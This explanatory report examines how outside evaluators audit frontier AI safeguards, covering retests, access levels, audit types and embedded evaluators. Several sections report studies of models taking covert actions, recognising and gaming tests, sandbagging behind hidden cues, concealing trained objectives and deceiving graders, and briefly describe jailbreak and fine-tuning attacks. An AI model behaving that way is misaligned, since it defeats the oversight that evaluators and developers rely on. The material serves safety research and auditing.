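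After a repair, the evaluator should rerun the original attack, try variants of it, and then search for new failures. The published record on GPT-5.5's safeguards doesn't include even a successful retest of the institute's attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. Such tests are useful for checking whether known faults return, but they are poor evidence that the model has no others.

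The retest should include material that the developer has not seen, because training can teach a model to pass particular tests without making it safer in general. OpenAI acknowledged this problem with GPT-5.2, whose prompt-injection tests came from the same data as its training and so did not show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, the company took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. That is a better test of whether resistance carries over to new attacks, but OpenAI still chose the attacker. An outside evaluator can keep some tests private or write new ones after the repair. Keeping a dangerous jailbreak secret for the retest would leave users exposed, so it is often better to report every jailbreak found and then look for new ones.

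### When the model recognises the test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that included several of these steps, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. To reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, OpenAI trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Apollo tested the models before and after this training, but it worked with OpenAI's researchers, so the assessment was not fully independent.

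Across 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The researchers designed these evaluations to provoke covert behaviour, so the rates cannot be used to predict how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Still, a roughly 30-fold reduction on unfamiliar evaluations is strong evidence that the training changed the models' behaviour in tests.

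It is less certain that the training changed the models' behaviour outside the tests. Their reasoning often mentioned that they seemed to be in an alignment test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning to describe the situation as a test, and more common when they altered it so that it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement. In the worst case, training could make a model better at recognising tests without changing its behaviour outside them, and a before-and-after comparison would still show an improvement.

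Models are now fairly good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 89 per cent of the time. Williams and colleagues found a wider gap with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

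A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one group of researchers found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But when a model recognises a test and behaves well, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether it did so because of the test. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

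In a late-2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that models can also behave better in production than in tests. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers. Their experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what a test measures help to explain the difference. An evaluator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use.

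OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. If this holds more widely, a test can help rank versions of a model with and without an intervention, even when it gives the wrong failure rate for both. The ranking could still mislead if the intervention changed how often the model recognised tests. The finding also rests on production data that outsiders can't check. The problem of models recognising tests seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

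Evaluators can at least measure awareness of being tested in both versions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two measures the UK institute uses. It counts how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and it asks the model to distinguish tests from real use. If both versions recognise the tests about equally often, awareness is less likely to explain a difference between them. It could still explain one, because one version might act on the recognition more than the other.

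Another approach is to make the test look like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed substantially between releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It also made large errors, such as predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

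### Where the builder has to help

An evaluator who couldn't build the intervention can still state the claim, compare two versions, calculate the bound, count needless refusals and search for new failures, as long as someone on the team knows the field well enough to choose good tests.

The builder has to supply the version without the intervention and, for a change made through training, a suitable earlier copy of the model. It also has to say which tests it used in training, so that the evaluator can tell whether a new test is unseen. Usually only the builder can provide recent production data to show whether the test results hold in production.

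Sometimes an outsider can't realistically run the experiment. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it by retraining it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to test this. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

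Such a review can reveal a badly designed experiment or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, reviewing a method can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. An evaluator who runs the comparison can catch more of these errors, but unless they can inspect how the developer made the two versions, they still have to trust the developer that the versions differ only in the intervention.

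## How much access does an evaluator need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to check. An evaluator with only a chat window can show that a filter lets a particular attack through, but can't tell whether the developer trained the model on the test questions or whether staff skipped a safety check to meet a deadline.

### Kinds of access

An evaluator with access to outputs can send requests and read the answers. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's reasoning traces, which can help them distinguish a model that can't do a dangerous task from one that is deliberately underperforming.

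A developer might help evaluators compare a system with and without an intervention by letting them switch off the filters, or by giving them a helpful-only model or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Access to weights and internals also lets an evaluator search systematically for attacks, look inside the model for signs of a behaviour, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the values it computes while processing an input. Gradients show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the result.

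Developers can also grant partial access to internals, which evaluators call grey-box access. For example, an evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of beginning its reply to a malware request with "Sure". An evaluator who saw only outputs would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. An evaluator who saw the probabilities could read off the figure from one request, but would still have to check whether such replies were harmful.

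Evaluators can also be given access to information about how the developer built and tested the system. Training data and records show what the model learned from, and documents describe how the safeguards work and what the developer's own tests found. Staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down. Casper, Kolt and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They point out that finding the right code and settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks, so an evaluator who can use the developer's saves a lot of time.

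### Matching access to the claim

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The levels are for testing dangerous capabilities, and the paper doesn't match them to claims about safeguards, but the access it lists for each level suggests roughly the following matches.

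| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Claims about an intervention it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, read its reasoning, use checkpoints and helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | System prompt, topics covered in safety training, design and performance of the safeguards | A filter cuts harmful answers to these requests by a given amount; a particular attack no longer works |
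| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data, see word probabilities and the filters' verdicts | Methods behind the developer's own tests | A particular filter caught the attack; safety training survives this attempt to undo it |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change its internal activity, test the filters separately from the model | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | The developer did not train on the test material; its published results match its internal ones |

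AL1 gives evaluators more access than the term "black-box" suggests. It includes versions with and without the safeguards, so an evaluator could do most of a before-and-after comparison of a filter. In practice, evaluators often get less. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, too few even for AL1. Outside evaluators had no more than about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

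Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum the EU's code of practice requires of AI developers, and that the leading companies could already offer AL2. The UK institute had part of AL2 when it tested GPT-5.6. It could see the classifiers' verdicts, which gave it a better chance of working out why an attack succeeded. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

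More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by querying the model, even for someone who has the full training data. Extra information is also little help to an evaluator who has no time to read it. None of the three levels includes interviews with staff, which an evaluator would need to judge a practice such as OpenAI's blocking evaluation. Evaluators inside a developer may find these interviews easier to arrange.

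### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mainly of sending queries and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries alone can't rule out failures on inputs nobody tried, and a developer can tune a model to pass known tests. An evaluator who sees only the final output also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

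Deeper access should allow evaluators to produce stronger attacks. With gradients, they can calculate which changes to an input are likely to bring the model closer to a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly. Researchers used this approach on models with public weights to produce several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models. Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

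Access to internals might provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can only collect examples in which it doesn't. But if no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would probably lack the information it needed to pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. A classifier might also fail because it was a poor one.

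*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, was more favourable to black-box access. It called this access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the answers come from the real system and so reflect how it would behave in practice. That reason is weaker for models that recognise when they are being tested. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum may not be enough, and the later paper also considered when auditors need more access.

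Developers have since changed their practice somewhat. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details of their design, known weaknesses and classifier scores. Researchers have also begun to test how much different kinds of access help by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

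### What auditing games have found

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes one such auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then to conceal this objective when questioned. Hubinger, one of the researchers, said making the model took several months.

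Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it requests. The first three found the hidden objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

Four teams are too few to strongly support white-box access. If access made no difference and one team failed anyway, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which of them mattered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the other teams' success largely to the samples of training data. The fourth team might therefore have succeeded without the weights if it had been able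 to read some of the training data.

A later game showed that auditors with access to the weights can still fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK institute on sandbagging, or concealing an ability during tests. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a hidden cue. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

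The auditing team had the weights and 160 person-hours, but at first it could not train the models. It judged only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and confidently picked a sandbagging model as the only one fit for deployment. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it judged two correctly.

The auditors used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also flagged harmless ones, and the team did not trust them. Training was more useful, because both sandbagging models performed a task at full strength after training on a single correct demonstration of it. However, some harmless models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an evaluator who only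 wants to know what a model can do.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people can't forget the answer once they have seen it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 models each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

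With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised that to between 51.6 and 58 per cent. These were black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. One had the audited model continue a piece of raw text, and another had it write the user's next message. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internals helped less, and some made the results worse. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

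One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts, and in 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent made the model write messages as the user, it invented users who claimed to work there. This gave the agent the idea of testing how the model treated staff from different companies.

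These results count against the idea that access to a model's internals always helps an auditor. But a normal customer account may not be enough, because the best black-box tools required more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often used its tools badly. In one case, a tool that read the model's internals pointed towards the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Human experts might have made better use of the same clue.

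An official can't use any of this research to estimate how likely an audit is to succeed at each access level. Taylor and colleagues warn that one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice round, can't provide statistical guarantees. But one failure is enough to show that competent auditors with access to a model's weights can be confidently wrong. A clean audit therefore doesn't prove that a model has no hidden faults, even when the auditors could look inside it.

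The auditors in these exercises also had a harder task than most evaluators of safety interventions. They had to work out what was wrong with a model, whereas someone assessing a filter usually has a specific claim to test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one. An evaluator may therefore need less access to test a claim about one safeguard than to search a model for unknown faults. However, the researchers planted all these faults, and accidental ones could be easier or harder to find.

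### Why developers limit access

Giving outsiders deeper access creates risks for the developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report on these risks for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff, and Google supported the work.

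The most obvious risk is theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and can try to remove its safeguards. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a competitor can send a model huge numbers of requests and train a partial copy on the answers. Someone who learns enough about a developer's data and training methods may be able to build a similar model without copying anything. The taskforce rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous access overall, and ordinary querying as one of the least dangerous.

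Sensitive material can also leak by accident. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the model's weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A stolen password or an account left open after an evaluation could cause other leaks.

Some of what evaluators handle would be dangerous if misused. A list of working jailbreaks would be useful to an attacker, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that detailed test transcripts might contain dangerous information about pathogens.

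Access also takes time. The developer's staff have to set up and supervise the evaluation, and a long evaluation may delay a release. If the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluator may test a version that differs too much from the one users receive.

These risks are plausible, but there is little public evidence that outside evaluators have caused serious harm. Most of the incidents Hurel and colleagues cite involve criminals, competitors, insiders or contractors. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that their severity ratings are only indicative. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. They also point out that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, so security may not be their only reason for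 refusing.

### Safer ways to give access

An evaluator can analyse a model's internals without being able to copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access". The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator submits an analysis through an online interface and gets back only the results. In one proposed version, the evaluator first develops a test on a mock model with mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real model and data.

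An evaluator who receives only results might still be able to reconstruct some of the weights from the right combination of internal values, so the interface has to block some requests. If the developer alone decides which ones, it could also block a test it expects to fail. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone adjudicates.

For evaluators who work directly with model weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer that protect the data and programs inside them. Charnock and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time, and many privacy-preserving tools were not yet efficient enough for large computations.

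An evaluator can also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Working on site gives evaluators more flexibility than working through an interface, but it costs more, and the developer has to screen them.

Much of the remaining protection is ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware login keys, accounts that expire automatically, and regular reviews of evaluators' activity. These measures are worth taking at every access level because a stolen password or forgotten account can make any other risk worse.

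Contracts can address risks that technology can't prevent. Hurel and colleagues suggest terms that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report security breaches and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. In return, the developer could agree not to hold evaluators liable for research done in good faith. Financial auditors already see confidential information under similar arrangements, but in the United States they also face enforcement by public authorities, which a private contract can't replace.

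Standard terms would reduce the cost as well, because the two sides would not have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the work.

Hurel and colleagues advise evaluators to request only the access they need for a particular test. This rule is sensible but can be hard to follow at the start, because someone who doesn't know that a system has two filters can't ask to test them separately. A developer could address this by describing its safeguards first and then agreeing with the evaluator on access to the model for each claim.

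Evaluators should also publish what access they had, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A report that an evaluator "found no serious problems" is much weaker evidence if the evaluator spent a week sending requests to the model than if they spent a month with the unprotected model and the developer's test records.

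## What kinds of third-party audit exist?

People use the word "audit" for anything from a week of test questions to a year-long inspection of a company's records. Audits take six main forms.

| Form | What the evaluator examines | Standard | Typical length | What a favourable report supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited model test | What one model can do or tends to do | Chosen by the evaluator or the developer | Days to weeks | The testers did not find the dangerous ability or behaviour in the time they had |
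| Safeguard test | A filter or other protection under attack | The developer's claim about the safeguard | Days to weeks | These attacks failed against this version |
| Compliance review | Records, staff and systems | The developer's own safety framework | Varies; may recur every year | The developer did what it had promised |
| Safety case review | A written argument and its evidence | Sound reasoning and sufficient evidence | Weeks to months | The conclusion follows, if the evidence is accurate |
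| Government institute test | A model, its safeguards or both | Usually none that binds the developer | Days to weeks, sometimes in several rounds | The same as for a model or safeguard test, but on the word of a public body |
| Continuous audit of the whole organisation | Models, computing hardware and management | Company policy, law and industry practice | Years | The company's practices meet the standard, until something important changes |

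Government institutes use much the same methods as private testers but may know things that developers don't, especially in classified fields. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because public agencies struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models.

Who controls publication also affects what a reader can conclude. Organisations that carry out narrow reviews for Anthropic, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish their findings, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Under such terms, a reader who sees only favourable results can't tell whether there were also unfavourable ones.

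### Three purposes

The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by their purpose, which can be confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose a developer gives its model a biology quiz and concludes from the low score that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. An assessor could rerun the quiz, which might reveal a scoring error. They could review the method and ask whether the quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of textbook microbiology. Or they could do what the Forum calls a holistic review and ask whether a low score justifies releasing the model. Assessors seldom rerun everything, and usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

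In a robustness assessment, outsiders test a safety claim with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Teams that reach the same conclusion by different methods provide better evidence than the same test run twice. But the Forum warns that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

Supplementation, which is close to first-party work, means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's own use.

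### Compliance reviews

By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks they will watch for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, so Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent reviewer check. Several of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

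The reviewer first needs something definite to check, because many commitments are vague. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety documents accurate after a model's release. It could break this promise into controls, such as naming two employees to monitor the documents and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer would then test a random sample of the controls. The reviewer could instead grade how mature each process is on a five-step scale, or grade the original promise directly. Grading the promise is cheapest but leaves the most room for interpretation.

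The evidence can come from four levels of the company. Organisation charts and board minutes show how it intends to manage safety, and internal reports and approval emails show whether it has set up the necessary processes. The reviewer has to interview staff or watch them work to learn whether they follow those processes. System logs and direct tests show whether the technical measures are in place. Employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation, so Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

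No existing type of firm has all the skills for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high for compliance reviews and handling secrets, but low for AI expertise. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR high for AI expertise but low for compliance reviews. For anything beyond a minimal review, they recommend a joint team of accountants to check the records and specialists to judge the tests.

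Reviews with the same name could differ greatly in value. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and domain experts use all four levels of evidence every year, the public gets a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Even a comprehensive review covers only whether the company followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues call a review of whether the framework is good enough an adequacy review. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an online essay about New York's AI safety law, argues that judging companies by their own frameworks rewards them for writing frameworks that are easy to satisfy.

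A company can also change its framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same models might have crossed the old one. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a compliance reviewer would not have to ask for them.

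### Safety case reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer checks the argument's assumptions and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming without good reason that attackers will be incompetent.

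METR has reviewed several written risk assessments by Anthropic, which are similar to safety cases. For its 2025 pilot, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it (METR, 2025). Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. An outsider who can read the internal criticism has a better chance of noticing when the final report leaves out a serious objection.

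METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally represented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. This finding is about the report's argument and does not establish that the model is safe. Documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, and a reviewer who runs no tests is unlikely to discover a new way around those safeguards.

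### One claim, three conclusions

Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard blocks dangerous biological advice, and three outside teams assess the claim.

The first team tests the safeguard by sending 3,000 independent requests for dangerous advice, and gets no harmful answers. Its experts also spend two weeks looking for a jailbreak and don't find one. The team can conclude that the failure rate for requests like these is probably below 0.1 per cent, and that people with its skills would not easily find a jailbreak.

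Another team reviews compliance. The developer's framework requires it to have outside biologists test the filter before release, and to withhold the model if the filter misses more than 2 per cent of their requests. The team finds in the records that the biologists tested the filter, that it missed 1.5 per cent, and that managers then approved the release. The team concludes that the developer followed its framework, and doesn't have to consider whether 2 per cent is too many.

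The remaining team reviews the safety case without sending the model any requests. The developer argues that serious harm is very unlikely because the filter stops most dangerous requests and account bans stop anyone who keeps trying. The team accepts the evidence about the filter but finds no evidence that bans deter people who open new accounts, so it concludes that the developer has not shown the risk to be low.

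These reports don't contradict one another. A company seeking good publicity could quote the test and the compliance review, and a careless reader might conclude that the safety case was sound too.

All three teams might also miss places where the filter isn't running. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million chats with contractors. Even a perfect test of the filter in the public product would not have revealed this. An auditor would have needed to ask where else the company used its models.

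### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an accurate audit of one part of a company as a verdict on the whole company. For example, the company may have a riskier model that it uses only internally, or may change a filter's settings the week after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves. For these reasons, they want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

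They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. (These are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3.) A higher level doesn't mean a safer company, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

**AAL-1: limited assurance.** The audit covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of it, see word probabilities and switch safety classifiers on and off. The company provides a limited set of internal information and interviews with key staff, and the auditor largely accepts its statements without checking them. An audit at this level is enough to find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a basic failure in a safeguard, but not to discover that staff ignore a written rule. A typical conclusion might be that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks that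 the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

In an **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They get grey-box access to the key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety cases, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one in use. That last check would have been useful with GPT-5.5's final safeguards. An AAL-2 audit can expose negligence or cherry-picked results, but it still depends on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

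**AAL-3: high assurance.** The auditors no longer assume the company is honest. They have white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision, and they monitor training and deployment continuously. They also track how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. They should be able to detect most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who tampered with the monitoring or the hardware might still deceive them.

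**AAL-4: very high assurance.** The auditors assume that a company with ample resources will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams carry out unannounced inspections and take sample hardware apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Someone could still cheat with a method nobody had thought of.

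| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When it might be ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

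Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. The levels are based on reasoning and experience in other industries, not on measured detection rates. Auditors with deeper access to a model did not always do better in the auditing games, which gives some reason for caution. But the scale does make auditors state what they are taking on trust. A reader who suspects a company of lying should give little weight to an AAL-1 report, however thorough its tests were.

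### How far practice has come

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and few assessments looked at how a company managed its risks. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

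Outside assessments have become more ambitious since then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than previous outside evaluators.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to the engineers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal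 use.

This work is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in duration and access. But Apollo is assessing selected claims about models, not the whole company, and it lacks the authority to examine anything it likes, which AAL-3 would require. Even METR's new employee-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data and details of how the models are built, according to Infobae.

### Who decides what outsiders assess?

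The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Developers know their own systems best, and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, puts more emphasis on the developers' conflict of interest. He founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, on the idea that AI companies should not assess their own work. At present "they kind of write their own rules," he told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*.

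The two sides agree on more than this suggests, since Brundage and colleagues also say that audits complement internal safety work and don't replace it. An auditor who visits for three months can't fix a filter every time someone finds a way around it.

The Forum differs from Brundage and colleagues mainly over who controls the assessment. It describes developers engaging outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the audit when they find something worrying. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure.

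The Forum and AVERI both have a stake in auditing. The Forum's members are the companies that auditors would inspect. AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits, but its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that could use audits to check whether companies meet its standards.

Brundage and colleagues have the better argument on control. A developer's knowledge of its own systems is a good reason to involve its staff in an assessment, but not to let it choose which claims outsiders may test. Developers still mostly make that choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's own governing bodies, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so as of September 2026, according to The Next Web. Three US states have begun to create a legal basis for such audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the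 foundation for third-party audits*.

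## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a time, with access to its internal systems, documents or staff.

An ordinary outside evaluation gives evaluators much less access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it query two versions of the model, read the model's raw chain of thought and see updated answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk. METR could learn a lot about the finished model, but little about how it came to behave as it did. For everything else, METR had only OpenAI's answers to questions it already knew to ask.

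An insider can follow a model through training. Suppose a model starts deceiving its graders halfway through a training run and later appears to stop. An evaluator who has only the finished model may be unable to tell whether training removed the deception or taught the model to hide it. An insider with checkpoints and transcripts from the run can examine what the model was doing when the deception appeared to stop.

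With records of what the developer changed and when, and checkpoints from before and after each change, an evaluator inside the company might be able to tell which changes to GPT-6 Astra's training improved its alignment.

Internal documents and messages can also show how the company made its decisions. For example, messages might show that staff waited for OpenAI's blocking evaluation but treated it as a formality. Employees often know about weak points that nobody has written down. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

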